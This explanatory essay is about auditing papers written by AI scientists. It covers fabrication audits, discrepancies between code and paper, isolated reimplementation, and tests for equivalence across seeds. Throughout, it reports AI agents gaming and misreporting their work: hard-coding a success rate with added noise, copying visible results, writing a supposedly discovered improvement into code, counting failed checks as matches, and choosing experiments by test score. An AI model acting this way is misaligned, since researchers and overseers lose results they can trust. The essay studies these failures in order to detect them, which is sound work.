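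| Result fabrication | 206 | 3.0% | Reported value conflicts with stored logs or result files (85.9%) |

Nearly four-fifths of the fabricated claims fall under "experiment", meaning the code's procedure differs from the paper's. Besides fixed values like the 0.85, the common reasons were a formula or metric that gives wrong values (24.0%) and steps whose logic or order differs from the description (18.8%).

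Only 10.2% of the 206 "result" cases, about 21 claims, rested on a conflict with re-execution. The study wasn't a fair test of whether reading finds more faults than running the code, because reading came first and execution covered only the claims that reading had left open. When a claim had several faults, the agent also recorded only the earliest, in the order data, experiment, result. If execution had gone first, it might well have exposed many of the roughly 177 values that conflict with stored logs. The hard-coded success rate is better evidence for reading, because no number of reruns would have exposed it.

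Six researchers checked the agent's detections in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 out of 144, a precision of 98.6%. They agreed less often about the type of fault, choosing the same label for 119 of the 142. They did not look for faults that the agent had missed, so Chen and colleagues have no measure of recall. Recall may have been low. On the same 30 papers, a second coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, flagged 337 claims, and the researchers confirmed 270. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the agent that Chen and colleagues chose for the full study missed at least 128 of those 270, and the 21.2% could be a considerable undercount.

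The overall share of fabricated claims is also an average over very different sources, ranging from 0.4% for FARS to 53.6% for MLR-Agent. The share of papers with at least one fabricated claim ranged from 10.0% for FARS to 81.5% for rejected Agents4Science submissions, and was 59.3% for accepted ones. More than half of the 6,978 claims came from Agents4Science, so a different mix of papers would have given a different overall share.

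The word "fabrication" suggests an intention to deceive, which this method doesn't establish. Chen and colleagues apply the word to any mismatch between the described and the coded method, or between reported and obtained results, including a wrong dataset name or an ordinary coding bug. Baumgärtner and Gurevych list several innocent causes of discrepancies in human work: somebody updates the code after the text is finished, simplifies the text for readers, or writes the paper without having written the code. An AI scientist can go wrong in the same ways, especially if separate agents do the programming and the writing. Even the 0.85 could be a placeholder that the system never replaced. A checker can report what the paper describes, what the code does and which numbers are affected without judging motive.

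Fei and colleagues also found discrepancies to be common. They gave 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields to eight combinations of model and agent software, and had another agent examine all 800 runs. The code diverged from the described method in 72.1% of the runs, and 60.5% contained claims that the examining agent could not trace to any run. These figures count runs with at least one such fault, so they can't be compared with a percentage of claims. The examining agent's labels agreed well, though not perfectly, with those of human experts on a sample of 50 runs. Fei and colleagues also observe that the research agent had usually saved the evidence against a claim in the run's own folder but never compared it with the report.

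### What a successful rerun says about discrepancies

A checker with little time could rerun the code first and read only the code that fails, if code that returns the right numbers usually also follows the paper. Shen and colleagues provide the counts needed to test this. They started with 188 repositories produced by AutoSOTA, an automated system for improving on published machine-learning results. They excluded 92, of which 79 lacked a dataset or trained model, 10 lacked code and 3 lacked a report. In the other 96, language models flagged possible discrepancies and three of the authors verified them. The authors also inspected the repositories where the models had found nothing.

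They found at least one discrepancy in 28 repositories, and 33 repositories reproduced their reported numbers. Eight were in both groups. The percentages below are own arithmetic from those counts, not figures that Shen and colleagues give:

| Outcome of the rerun | Discrepancy | No discrepancy | Total | Chance of a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers reproduced | 8 | 25 | 33 | 24% |
| Numbers not reproduced | 20 | 43 | 63 | 32% |
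| All repositories | 28 | 68 | 96 | 29% |

Of these repositories, 29% contain a discrepancy between the code and the paper. The share is 24% among those that reran successfully and 32% among those that did not. A checker who compared the code with the paper only after a failed rerun would have missed the discrepancies in eight of the 33 repositories that reran successfully.

The sample is too small to estimate these percentages precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 13% to 41% after a successful rerun and from about 22% to 44% after an unsuccessful one, so the data are consistent with either no link or a moderately strong link between the two checks. All the repositories come from one system, and the count excludes those with missing data or models, which might be worse in other ways too. The 63 unsuccessful reruns include blocked ones, which didn't test the reported numbers.

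The 28 repositories also have different kinds of issues. Seven of the issues are data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the training process. Leakage is a serious fault, but it contradicts the paper only if the paper says the test data was kept separate from training. Shen and colleagues' seven main categories contain 27 issues in total, so at least one of the 28 repositories must have been included because of an issue in the "others" category, such as a missing dependency or an undocumented setting.

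ReAgent's reading stage caught seven of the eight repositories that had reproduced their numbers despite a discrepancy. Across all 96 repositories, it found 23 of the 28 with discrepancies, and the published accuracy figures imply that it also flagged 16 in which the authors had found nothing wrong. A simpler auditor, which Shen and colleagues adapted from Luo and colleagues' work, found all 28 by flagging 94 of the 96. With either tool, a person still has to check the flagged code.

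### What neither the paper nor the code shows

Suppose the household compared its gas use in nine ways, and eight of them showed hardly any saving. It wrote up the ninth and deleted the rest. The page and the spreadsheet now match exactly, but the 12% saving is still misleading, because with nine attempts, one was fairly likely to look good by chance.

An AI scientist can make many such attempts in an afternoon. Luo and colleagues tested how two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which experiment to take forward. They ranked sets of five candidate experiments by their scores on the training data and on validation data, which are examples set aside for choosing between versions. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate ranked last on the other measures had the best test score. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the last-ranked candidate.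 Afterwards it picked that candidate in 49% of 200 trials. For Agent Laboratory the share rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result, even when the winning experiment's code matches the paper, because the winner will often be a candidate that scored well on that test data by chance.

The logs, if the system kept them, can hold evidence of faults that the paper doesn't show. Luo and colleagues tested how much the logs and code help a language model detect four faults: an unsuitable choice of benchmark, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and selective reporting of runs. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and inserted some of the faults by hand. The model correctly judged whether a project had the fault 51.4% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time from the paper, logs and code. For selective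 reporting, the share of affected projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

The experiment didn't test a model given the code without the logs, so it can't show how much each contributed. The logs probably matter more for finding discarded runs, because an agent that tidies its repository leaves no trace of them in the final code. The model given both also wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects, so a checker still needs to confirm its verdicts.

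Reviews based on the manuscript also did badly in Chen and colleagues' study. The coding agent classed 1,027 claims from the Agents4Science conference as fabricated, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of them.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, propose that authors submit experiment logs with every paper, partly because companies that won't release code have little reason to withhold logs. Logs can establish that the reported numbers came from real training and evaluation. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that logs don't rule out data leakage, a doctored dataset, or a program that looks up the right answers by each example's identifier. A log the agent wrote is also weaker evidence than one the surrounding software recorded automatically, since the agent can edit its own files. Whoever commissions the work can set up automatic logging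 before the first run and ask for the total number of runs along with the paper.

### Which document states the claim

A checker who finds a discrepancy still has to decide whether to correct the paper or the code. Hicsonmez and colleagues give priority to the paper because it conveys the ideas and the reasons for believing them. They treat the code as support, so it must be faithful to the paper. The argument for giving priority to the code is that it produced the numbers. Ince, Hatton and Graham-Cumming's complaint about ambiguous prose also supports this view, because a vague sentence can't establish what a program did.

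I don't think these positions conflict. The code determines what the experiment tested, so when the paper describes something else, the paper's claim is untested and the numbers are evidence for a different claim. One AutoSOTA report describes a fall in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 on a standard dataset for estimating treatment effects. It credits the improvement to "propensity features", which are estimates of how likely each person was to receive the treatment. Shen and colleagues found that the code instead used an S-learner, which fits a single model with the treatment as one of its inputs. The lower error, if genuine, is evidence for the S-learner version, and the report contains no evidence about propensity features.

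If the description and the code don't match, the author can rewrite the description to fit the code, or change the code to fit the description and rerun the experiment. Rewriting the description is enough if the method in the code is worth reporting. For example, one more sentence about the sigmoid would make the FiLM paper match its repository. Rewriting would not be enough for the success rate of 85.5%, because an accurate description would be that the author assumed a value of 0.85 and added noise.

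An AI scientist probably shouldn't choose the repair itself. If it is told to remove discrepancies, it has a strong incentive to edit the paper, because changing a sentence takes seconds and a new experiment may take days. The paper would then match the code, but the hypothesis would have been changed to fit the result. It therefore helps to compare both with the original assignment. If the assignment was to find out whether propensity features reduce the error, an accurate description of an S-learner doesn't answer that question. The checker should keep the first version of the paper and record whether the author changed the paper or the code.

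If a choice appears in the code but not in the paper, the code is the only record of it, so there is no conflict to resolve. The author should add the choice to the paper, because the published method is incomplete without it.

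## Reimplementing the method from the written description

A checker who reimplements a method from the paper has only the text, so each gap in it forces a decision, and some of these decisions change the numbers. A checker who reads the paper beside its code can easily miss these gaps, because the code supplies what the text leaves out. Writing new code also avoids repeating mistakes in the old code. If the old code leaves the square root out of RMSE, for instance, a checker who writes the formula afresh is unlikely to do the same.

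### The procedure

1. Ask somebody other than the reimplementer to extract the method from the paper and remove the results. The extract should keep the data sources, the rules for including records, the formulas, the settings and the metric, along with each table's labels and empty cells. Besides the numbers, it should leave out words that reveal the outcome, such as "improves" in a title. If the paper refers to an appendix for a list of variables, copy the list. Then compare the extract with the paper, since a detail lost at this stage will later look like a fault in the paper or the new code.

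2. Isolate the reimplementer, which means keeping the supplied code and the reported results out of reach. Set up a machine or container that holds the extract, the empty tables and the data, and nothing else. An agent should start in a new session, with no memory of the original project and no web access beyond software documentation. Physical separation is safer than an instruction not to look. Kohler and colleagues left the original papers and code on the same machine, outside the agents' workspace, and then had to search the logs for breaches.

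3. Log every choice that the text leaves open, at the moment of making it. Note the passage, the plausible readings, the one chosen and the reason. Where the text is silent, follow the usual practice of the field.

4. Test the new code on invented data with a known answer. For the household, this could be a set of artificial readings in which gas use falls by exactly 10%. Such tests let the reimplementer find bugs without the paper's numbers.

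5. Freeze the new code before comparing anything. Save the code, the log, the settings and the results, and give a dated copy to somebody else. Set the tolerance by this point too. If the method involves random draws, run it with several seeds, so that the comparison can allow for the spread.

6. Compare the results and record a verdict for each claim: matched, mismatched or blocked. Only then open the supplied code. The reimplementer may go on to correct the new code, but must report the corrected results separately, because the comparison prompted the correction.

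A neighbour who reimplements the household's analysis might keep a log like this:

| What the page leaves open | Plausible readings | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which period counts as "before" | The previous winter, or the previous twelve months | The previous winter, because the heating is off in summer |
| What to do about days with no reading | Skip them, or estimate them from the days on either side | Skip them, because this adds no invented data |
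| How to allow for the weather | Compare days of similar temperature, or adjust every day by a formula | Compare similar days, because the page gives no formula |

The log covers only the gaps that the reimplementer notices. Nothing on the page suggests that a fortnight is missing, so the neighbour has no reason to record a choice about it. That gap shows up only in the comparison, where the neighbour's saving is 9% and the one reported on the page is 12%.

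### What the reimplementer must not see

The neighbour's log has three entries with two readings each, which makes eight versions of the analysis. If these versions give savings from 7% to 13%, a neighbour who knows the target can try them until one comes out near 12%. The result will look like a successful reimplementation, although the neighbour chose the method to fit the answer.

Knowing the reported result also biases debugging. If the paper reports 12%, a programmer who gets 9% will look for a mistake, and one who gets 12% will probably stop looking. Errors that push the result towards the reported number are therefore more likely to remain in the code than errors that push it away.

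An agent may even skip the search. Kohler and colleagues let the agents see the results in early versions of their system, and the agents often copied them.

A milder version of the problem arises when the reimplementer has to rebuild a missing part. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) asked the coding agent Claude Code to reproduce and then improve on eleven published algorithms. One of the papers, on network security, relied on a proprietary simulation engine, so the agent wrote a simpler substitute and calibrated it to approximate the paper's set-up. If a checker tunes a simulator until it gives a reported number, the match is no longer evidence for that number.

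Suwannik also gives a reason to show the agent the reported tables, which is that comparing its output with them helped detect errors in formulas. The checker can still get this benefit by showing the tables only after freezing the code, so that the first result stays on record as an independent one. Suwannik did not audit the agent's code, and found that the agent had sometimes used the wrong data file or a synthetic dataset without flagging a problem, so agreement with a table would not have been enough to show that it had run the right experiment.

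If the reimplementer questions the authoring agent and it answers from its repository, a match shows only that the paper and the answers together are enough to reproduce the result. An agent without access to its repository or logs may give a plausible account of a run it has no record of. It is best to send each question through a third person, who has the agent answer by amending the paper. The reimplementer then works from the amended paper, and the amendments show where the first version was unclear or incomplete.

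### Reimplementing 48 social-science papers

Kohler and colleagues followed most of this procedure on a large scale. They chose papers in economics and political science that the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, had classed as fully reproducible from the original code. Of 109 papers, 59 met this standard, and 48 of those also had enough data and readable tables. Somebody had already confirmed that the supplied code for these papers produces the reported numbers, so a mismatch between the two can't explain a failed reimplementation.

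A language model extracted each paper's methods and emptied its results tables, which numbered 222 and had 14,214 cells in all. Agents then wrote a Python script for each table to fill in the cells. Most of the original code was in Stata or R, two languages for statistics, and none of it was mainly in Python. Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5) with four scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools and returning their output.

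Two audits checked for cheating. In the first, a program searched the logs for file paths and web addresses outside the permitted workspace, and a language model reviewed the same logs. Kohler and colleagues inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated any with a leak. In the second, a language model looked for hard-coded values, which are results an agent typed into a script instead of computing them from the data. It rated 293 runs clean and 42 not clean. The 42 had a lower average grade (2.55 against 3.03 on a scale up to 5), so hard-coding doesn't seem to have inflated the overall scores.

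The models might also have memorised published results during training. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before the models' knowledge cutoff with five published after it and found no significant difference, but ten papers are too few to rule out an effect. Memorisation is much less of a concern for a new paper by an AI scientist, because the paper is not yet in any model's training data.

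Most of the results concern regression coefficients, which estimate how much an outcome changes with another variable. A coefficient's standard error indicates how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample.

| Measure | Lowest of the seven combinations | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients that the agent supplied at all | 67% | 88% |
| Supplied coefficients with the same sign as the original | 75% | 91% |
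| Supplied coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the original | Over 50% | Over 80% |

Sign agreement is an easy test, because an agent that guessed "positive" every time would have scored 68%. GPT-5.4 had both the highest score, 91% in a scaffold called OpenCode, and the lowest, 75% in one called mini-SWE-agent, so a checker who reports a failure should name the scaffold as well as the model. The 91% covers only the coefficients the agent supplied, which were 86% of those requested, so it gave the right sign for about 78% of the total.

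The threshold of 1.96 standard errors is generous too. It suits a comparison between two samples, but here both analyses use the same data, and two correct implementations of an ordinary regression should agree to the last printed digit. Suppose a paper reports a coefficient of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.0, just enough to be statistically significant. A reimplementation that returned 0.1 would be within the threshold, even though the effect had nearly disappeared. On the stricter test of an exact match after rounding, the strongest models reproduced more than 40% of the coefficients they supplied.

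Some of the largest differences were trivial. Kohler and colleagues informally inspected them and found that most came from inconsistent units, such as a paper reporting dollars when the dataset records cents. A checker should convert units before recording a mismatch.

Results also varied between runs. Two of the agents each reimplemented 20 papers three times. When Kohler and colleagues graded whole tables from A to F, more than 80% of the tables stayed within one grade across the three runs. Individual coefficients were less stable. In 25% to 32% of comparisons between two runs of the same agent, the coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single run is therefore a poor basis for judging a particular number, and the checker should repeat the whole reimplementation in a new session each time.

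### What caused the failures

For each table that matched poorly, another agent compared the new code with the original and traced the differences to their source. The most common source was an incomplete or incorrect description of the original code in the paper. Errors by the reimplementing agent were the second most common, though they made up a fairly small share for the strongest agents. Missing data and faulty extracts caused some of the other differences.

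People then audited 53 of these differences, from six tables in four papers. They confirmed that 49 (92%) were meaningful. Of those 49, they agreed with the assigned source for only 33 (67%), judged it wrong for six and were unsure about ten. A second person reviewed 27 of the cases and gave the same answer about the source in just 13. When Kohler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 assign the sources instead of GPT-5.4, the share attributed to the reimplementing agent rose from 32.6% to 44.6% of 334 differences.

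There is good evidence that vague papers cause many failures, but not enough to say exactly what share. Part of the difficulty is that blame is often a matter of opinion. If a paper leaves out a step and the agent guesses badly, readers can disagree about whether the paper or the agent is at fault.

In two of their examples, the missing detail was small. One paper didn't explain how its dataset codes political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200, as the original code does, and got a better grade. In another paper, Claude Code assumed that the codes A1 and A2 indicated support for Democrats, but the correct codes were A4 and A5.

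The third paper reported an F-statistic, a number used to test a statistical model, without naming the version. The original Stata command gives the Kleibergen-Paap version. Claude Code used the default from a Python library and received a D for the table. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode worked out the Kleibergen-Paap version by hand and received a B.

The guess of 100 for Democrats was reasonable, because Voteview, a widely used database of votes in the US Congress, codes Democrats as 100 and Republicans as 200. Kohler and colleagues call 200 correct because the original script uses it, which is the right standard for measuring reproduction. But a checker who wants to know whether the paper is right should look up the party code in the dataset's documentation, because an original script can also contain the wrong one.

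These examples also show that the check can miss gaps in a paper. If an agent guesses a missing detail correctly, its result matches the paper's, and no one notices the gap unless the agent logged the guess. Stronger agents guess better, so they will expose fewer of these gaps, and the log will become more important as agents improve.

### Reimplementation in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried reimplementation both by hand and with agents, but they count very different things as success. Raff worked by hand, mostly on papers published from 2000 to 2017. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, built *PaperBench*, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) present Paper-replication, a set of instructions and automatic checks for a coding agent.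 In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) train an agent, Faraday, on Replica, a collection of 310 tasks, each of which is to reproduce one figure from a published paper.

| Work | What the reimplementer could see | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Raff | The paper and any replies from its authors, but not their code | Confirming at least 75% of the paper's claims, with looser rules for rankings and large speed-ups |
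| PaperBench | The paper with its results, but not the authors' code | A weighted share of rubric items, which cover writing the code, running it and matching the results |
| Hans and Bilionis | The paper with its results, but not the authors' code | Meeting a rule that the agent sets for each claim |
| Falck and colleagues | The paper without the figure in question | A language model's average score on five criteria |

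Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). Success was associated with how many times he had to read the paper, whether it specified its hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training), and whether the authors answered his emails. He didn't look at any released code, and success was not significantly associated with whether the authors had released it. A repository makes it possible to rerun an AI scientist's code, but it is not evidence that the paper's text is clear. The link with email replies is harder to interpret, because the answers may have filled gaps in the papers, or authors who reply may also write clearer papers.

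His criteria allow for harmless differences. If a paper claimed that a method was 700 times faster and his version was 300 times faster, he accepted the claim, because small inefficiencies in either program can produce such a gap. More than once, his version did better than the original. Because he was the only reimplementer and chose papers that interested him, his results can't establish a success rate for the whole field.

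PaperBench awards partial credit using rubrics that Starace and colleagues wrote with the papers' authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 items in total, so an agent can earn marks for suitable code even if none of the results match. At the launch in April 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% with the best of three attempts. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the 21.0% score doesn't show what agents can do now.

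Hans and Bilionis had an agent using GPT-5.4 work on four papers, three times each, without the authors' code. Across the 12 runs, the agent listed 158 claims to reproduce and recorded a match for all of them. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the agent could see each paper's results, made its own list of claims and set its own rule for each match. It had to write down the rule before judging its output, which prevents the crudest kind of adjustment. But the software did not mark a run as complete until every claim on the list matched, and an agent that stopped early received follow-up prompts to continue.

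Hans and Bilionis rechecked the numbers against thresholds the agent had not chosen. Of 39 results, 37 passed. The agent had counted the two failures as matches, but one had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, and the other 16.4% against a threshold of 10%. Separate runs also divided the same paper into different lists of claims, with 8, 8 and 25 claims in one case, so a statement that an agent matched all its claims means little without the list.

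Results that pass may still vary widely. In three runs, the agent estimated the same coefficient in a fluid flow equation with errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%, all below the 10% threshold. The original papers often didn't report their seeds or the data points they had sampled, so a reimplementer had no way to repeat the exact computation.

Replica comes closer to isolation, because Falck and colleagues remove the target figure from the paper. But the agent can still read the rest of the text and use the internet. It has only an hour and a fraction of one GPU, so it must often run a smaller experiment than the one in the paper. The judge gives credit for a faithful reduction, so a high score can mean that a small version of the experiment behaved as the paper describes, which is a weaker result than reproducing the reported numbers.

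Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a larger one, GPT-5.5, to write code. It had a higher average score than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on, and on 60% of held-out tasks, which came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. GPT-5.5 was also used to grade the results, even though it wrote Faraday's code and was one of the models Faraday was compared with.

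The judge's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The experts agreed with one another at 0.30, so the task is hard for people too. Falck and colleagues had also deliberately picked cases on which two versions of the judge disagreed. In a second study, the experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but these were cases in which the judge already rated Faraday much higher.

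The individual attempts are more useful to a checker than the scores. One figure was meant to test whether improvements discovered by a program also helped with other models and tasks. Faraday searched for improvements and tested what it found. A rival agent skipped the search, which was the subject of the experiment, and wrote a supposedly discovered improvement directly into the code. Another figure depended on a library of skills that an agent learns by exploring a game, but a rival supplied a ready-made library instead of having the agent learn the skills.

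Both shortcuts could produce a plausible figure without access to the original one, because the text describes the expected result. The extract therefore has to leave out the conclusion as well as the numbers. The checker also has to read the new code, just as with the supplied code, and confirm that it carries out the experiment.

### When two implementations share a mistake

A match is persuasive because two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Engineers have used this argument to design safer software by having several teams write a program to the same specification, so that the system can use the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the main assumption, that the teams' mistakes are independent, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

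Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all used the same specification and worked separately. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases. Most were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in 9,656 cases, just under 1%.

Given the failure rates of the 27 versions, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases if the failures had been independent (own arithmetic). Two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and eight failed at once in two cases. Some programmers had independently made the same error of comparing the cosines of two angles when the specification called for comparing the angles, which can give a different answer at limited precision.

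Joint failures were still rare, at about one case in 800. A second implementation remains good protection against one programmer's chance slips, but it protects less well against errors that are easy to make on that particular problem, because the second programmer may make them too.

Language models may share more of these temptations than people do, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. The models were answering set questions, so the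 60% can't be assumed to hold for research code.

The results from Kohler and colleagues are closer to the situation a checker faces. Pairs of agents received the same grade on 33% to 55% of the papers, and agents based on models from the same developer tended to agree more than chance would predict. This doesn't prove that the agents made the same mistakes, because two agents can also get the same low grade by failing at a difficult paper in different ways.

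In one of their examples, a table in a paper required a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The original code used a specialised routine for this, but all seven combinations of model and scaffold replaced it with something simpler. The replacements differed in detail, so their numbers may not have agreed, but every agent made the mistake of simplifying the analysis. A checker who used two of these agents and took the second as confirmation that the simpler analysis was right would have been misled.

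There are several ways to make a second implementation more independent:

- A different model, preferably from another developer, is less likely to fill a gap with the same guess. This matters most when the AI scientist and the reimplementer would otherwise use one model.
- A different programming language or library exposes results that depend on a default. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, for example, the Python library NumPy gives a standard deviation of 0.82 by default, and another Python library, pandas, gives 1. A change of language won't alter how a model reads the paper, however, so it does little about a misunderstanding.
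- A human reimplementer brings different habits and may notice that the described analysis makes no sense. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, teams without AI found more major coding errors than teams with it. But people share misconceptions too, as all of Knight and Leveson's programmers were human.

None of these changes helps with an error in the data, because every implementation uses the same data.

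### What a match or a failure establishes

If an isolated reimplementer gets the reported number, the text contains enough information to obtain it, at least for a reader who fills the gaps in the usual way. The number is also unlikely to come from a bug in the supplied code, unless the new code has the same bug. A rerun can't establish either point, and a more precise match is stronger evidence for both. A coefficient that agrees to three digits is unlikely to do so by chance, but if two methods are equally good, a reimplementation has an even chance of reproducing the claim that one beats the other.

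A reimplementation can match the reported score even if the method is unsound. If the paper describes a procedure in which test data leak into training, a reimplementer who follows it will reproduce the inflated score. A match also doesn't prove that the supplied code follows the paper, because two different procedures can give the same number on one dataset.

A failure is harder to interpret because it has three possible causes. The paper may omit or misstate a step, as with the missing fortnight, so the new code may follow the description correctly and still not reproduce the result. The new code may contain a bug or rest on a misreading. Or the original result may be wrong because it depended on a lucky seed, an error such as the missing square root, or a number that no experiment produced.

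Somebody had already reproduced the 48 papers' results from the original code, yet even the best agent's coefficients fell outside the generous threshold nearly 20% of the time. As a rough guide to how cautious to be, consider an AI scientist's paper with 100 results, ten of them wrong. If a reimplementer disagrees with all ten wrong results and with 20% of the 90 correct ones, 18 of the 28 disagreements will concern correct results. The share of wrong results is invented for illustration, but under these assumptions most disagreements would not be errors in the original.

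A second reimplementation makes a failure to reproduce the paper's result more informative. If two reimplementers work in isolation, use different models, and get results that match each other but not the paper, a bug in the new code is a less likely explanation, and the problem is probably in the text or the original result. If their results also differ from each other, their logs may show that they filled the same gap in the text differently, which suggests that the missing detail caused the disagreement.

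Sometimes the reimplementer can't produce a number because the paper doesn't define its metric or identify the data. The verdict on the claim is then "blocked", but the checker should still report the gap, which is a fault in the paper whether or not the claim is true.

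## When the results differ: finding the choice responsible

Random draws alone can make a reimplementation miss the reported number. Before spending days looking for a cause, a checker should find out whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose an AI scientist's paper reports that a new way of training a text classifier reaches a mean accuracy of 73.4% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6 (how far single runs typically fall from their mean). An isolated reimplementation, also run with five seeds, averages 72.1%, or 1.3 percentage points lower, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

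### Is there a difference to explain?

A mean of five runs would differ slightly with five other seeds. The standard error of the difference between two means measures how much the gap would vary with the seeds. With standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and n₁ and n₂ runs, it is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). Here that is √(0.36/5 + 0.49/5), or 0.41, so the gap is about three times its standard error. By Welch's t-test, a gap at least this large would occur only about 1.4% of the time if the two programs had the same true mean. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends this test for such comparisons.

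With so few runs, the test can show a false difference or miss a real one. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They got a p-value of 0.031, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, even though both groups came from the same program. When they compared two versions of a method, five runs of each gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that five runs of each would miss a true difference of the observed size 51% of the time. With ten runs of each, the p-value was 0.0037.

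Finding no significant difference is therefore not evidence that two programs agree. If the gap in the invented example were 0.3 instead of 1.3, the test would find no significant difference, but the data would still be compatible with a true difference of one point. If that counted as agreement, a checker could confirm any paper by running too few seeds.

To show agreement, the checker needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter. This is the tolerance from the earlier procedures, applied to means over seeds, and the checker must set it before seeing the results. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, count two methods as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the margin. Say the checker chose a margin of 0.5 points. There are three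 possible outcomes:

| Gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.53 to 2.07 | Mismatched, because the whole interval is outside the margin |
| 0.3 | −0.47 to 1.07 | Undecided, because the interval crosses the margin |
| 0.1, with 40 seeds each | −0.14 to 0.34 | Matched, because the whole interval is inside the margin |

An undecided comparison needs more seeds. If the checker can't afford them, the verdict is "blocked".

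Showing that the two programs agree can take many runs. For an 80% chance of showing agreement when the true means are equal, Knopov and Shvai's formula gives n ≥ 8.57(s₁² + s₂²)/δ² runs of each program, where δ is the margin. With the standard deviations above and a margin of 0.5, that is 30 runs each. Doubling the margin to 1.0 reduces this to about nine, after a correction for small samples.

Knopov compared two training methods with two runs each and found that their scores differed by less than 0.006. That was within the 0.01 margin, but the equivalence test still failed. Knopov and Shvai later estimated that a comparison of that size had only about a 3% chance of passing, and that 12 runs per method would be needed even if the methods were truly equal. The estimate of 12 is very uncertain because four runs give little information about the spread. The 95% interval for the required number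 is 4 to 3,542.

Papers often omit information this comparison needs. If a paper reports "73.4 ± 0.6" without saying what the 0.6 is, it could be a standard error instead of a standard deviation, in which case the gap is less than twice its standard error and no longer significant. A paper may also report a single run. Another run of a program that averaged 72.1 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.7, could plausibly score anywhere from 70.0 to 74.2, so a single reported 73.4 would be within the expected range. In both cases the checker can run the supplied code with several new seeds and measure the spread.

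### Rerun the baseline too

The paper's claim is probably that the new method beats an older one, the baseline. Suppose it reports 71.2% for the baseline, and so a gain of 2.2 points. A checker who subtracts the printed 71.2 from the reimplemented 72.1 will conclude that the gain has shrunk to 0.9. But these numbers come from different programs, and whatever lowered the new method's score may have lowered the baseline's as well. The only way to find out is to run the baseline in the new program:

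| | Reported | Reimplemented, first possibility | Reimplemented, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 73.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Baseline | 71.2 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Gain | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

In the first case, some difference between the programs affects both methods about equally, and the gain remains. In the second, something in the supplied code helps only the new method, so more than half of the gain is in doubt.

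If the checker finds the first, and both baselines have a standard deviation of 0.6, the reimplemented gain of 2.1 has a standard error of 0.41, so the new method clearly beats the baseline. It is harder to tell whether the gain is the same size as reported, because that comparison involves four noisy means, which raises the standard error to 0.56. The 90% interval for the change in the gain runs from about −0.9 to 1.1.

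A printed baseline score may also be lower than the baseline method can achieve. Gundersen and colleagues cite findings that researchers often tune their own method carefully and the baseline hardly at all, and that some papers compare a new method with old published scores that make the improvement look larger. The checker should therefore tune both methods with equal effort, and record this as a departure if the paper did something else.

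### Exchanging parts between the two programs

The reimplementer has frozen the new code and its results by now, so the checker may open the supplied code. The checker first runs it on the same machine and with the same library versions as the new program, so that neither can cause the gap. If the supplied code also gives about 72.1, the two programs agree, and the mismatch is between the supplied code's result and the paper's. If it gives 73.4, the programs differ somewhere, and the checker can look for the difference by moving parts from one to the other.

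Most machine-learning experiments divide into data preparation, the model, training and evaluation. Each stage produces something the next one uses, such as a table of prepared records or a list of predictions, so it is often possible to exchange files rather than code. For example, the neighbour could run the household's cleaned meter readings through the new analysis. If the saving changes from 9% to 12%, the cleaning is responsible for the difference.

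For the text classifier, the checker exchanges one stage at a time in both directions, with five seeds for each combination:

| Stage exchanged | New program, with this stage from the supplied code | Supplied code, with this stage from the new program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| Data preparation | 73.3 | 72.2 |
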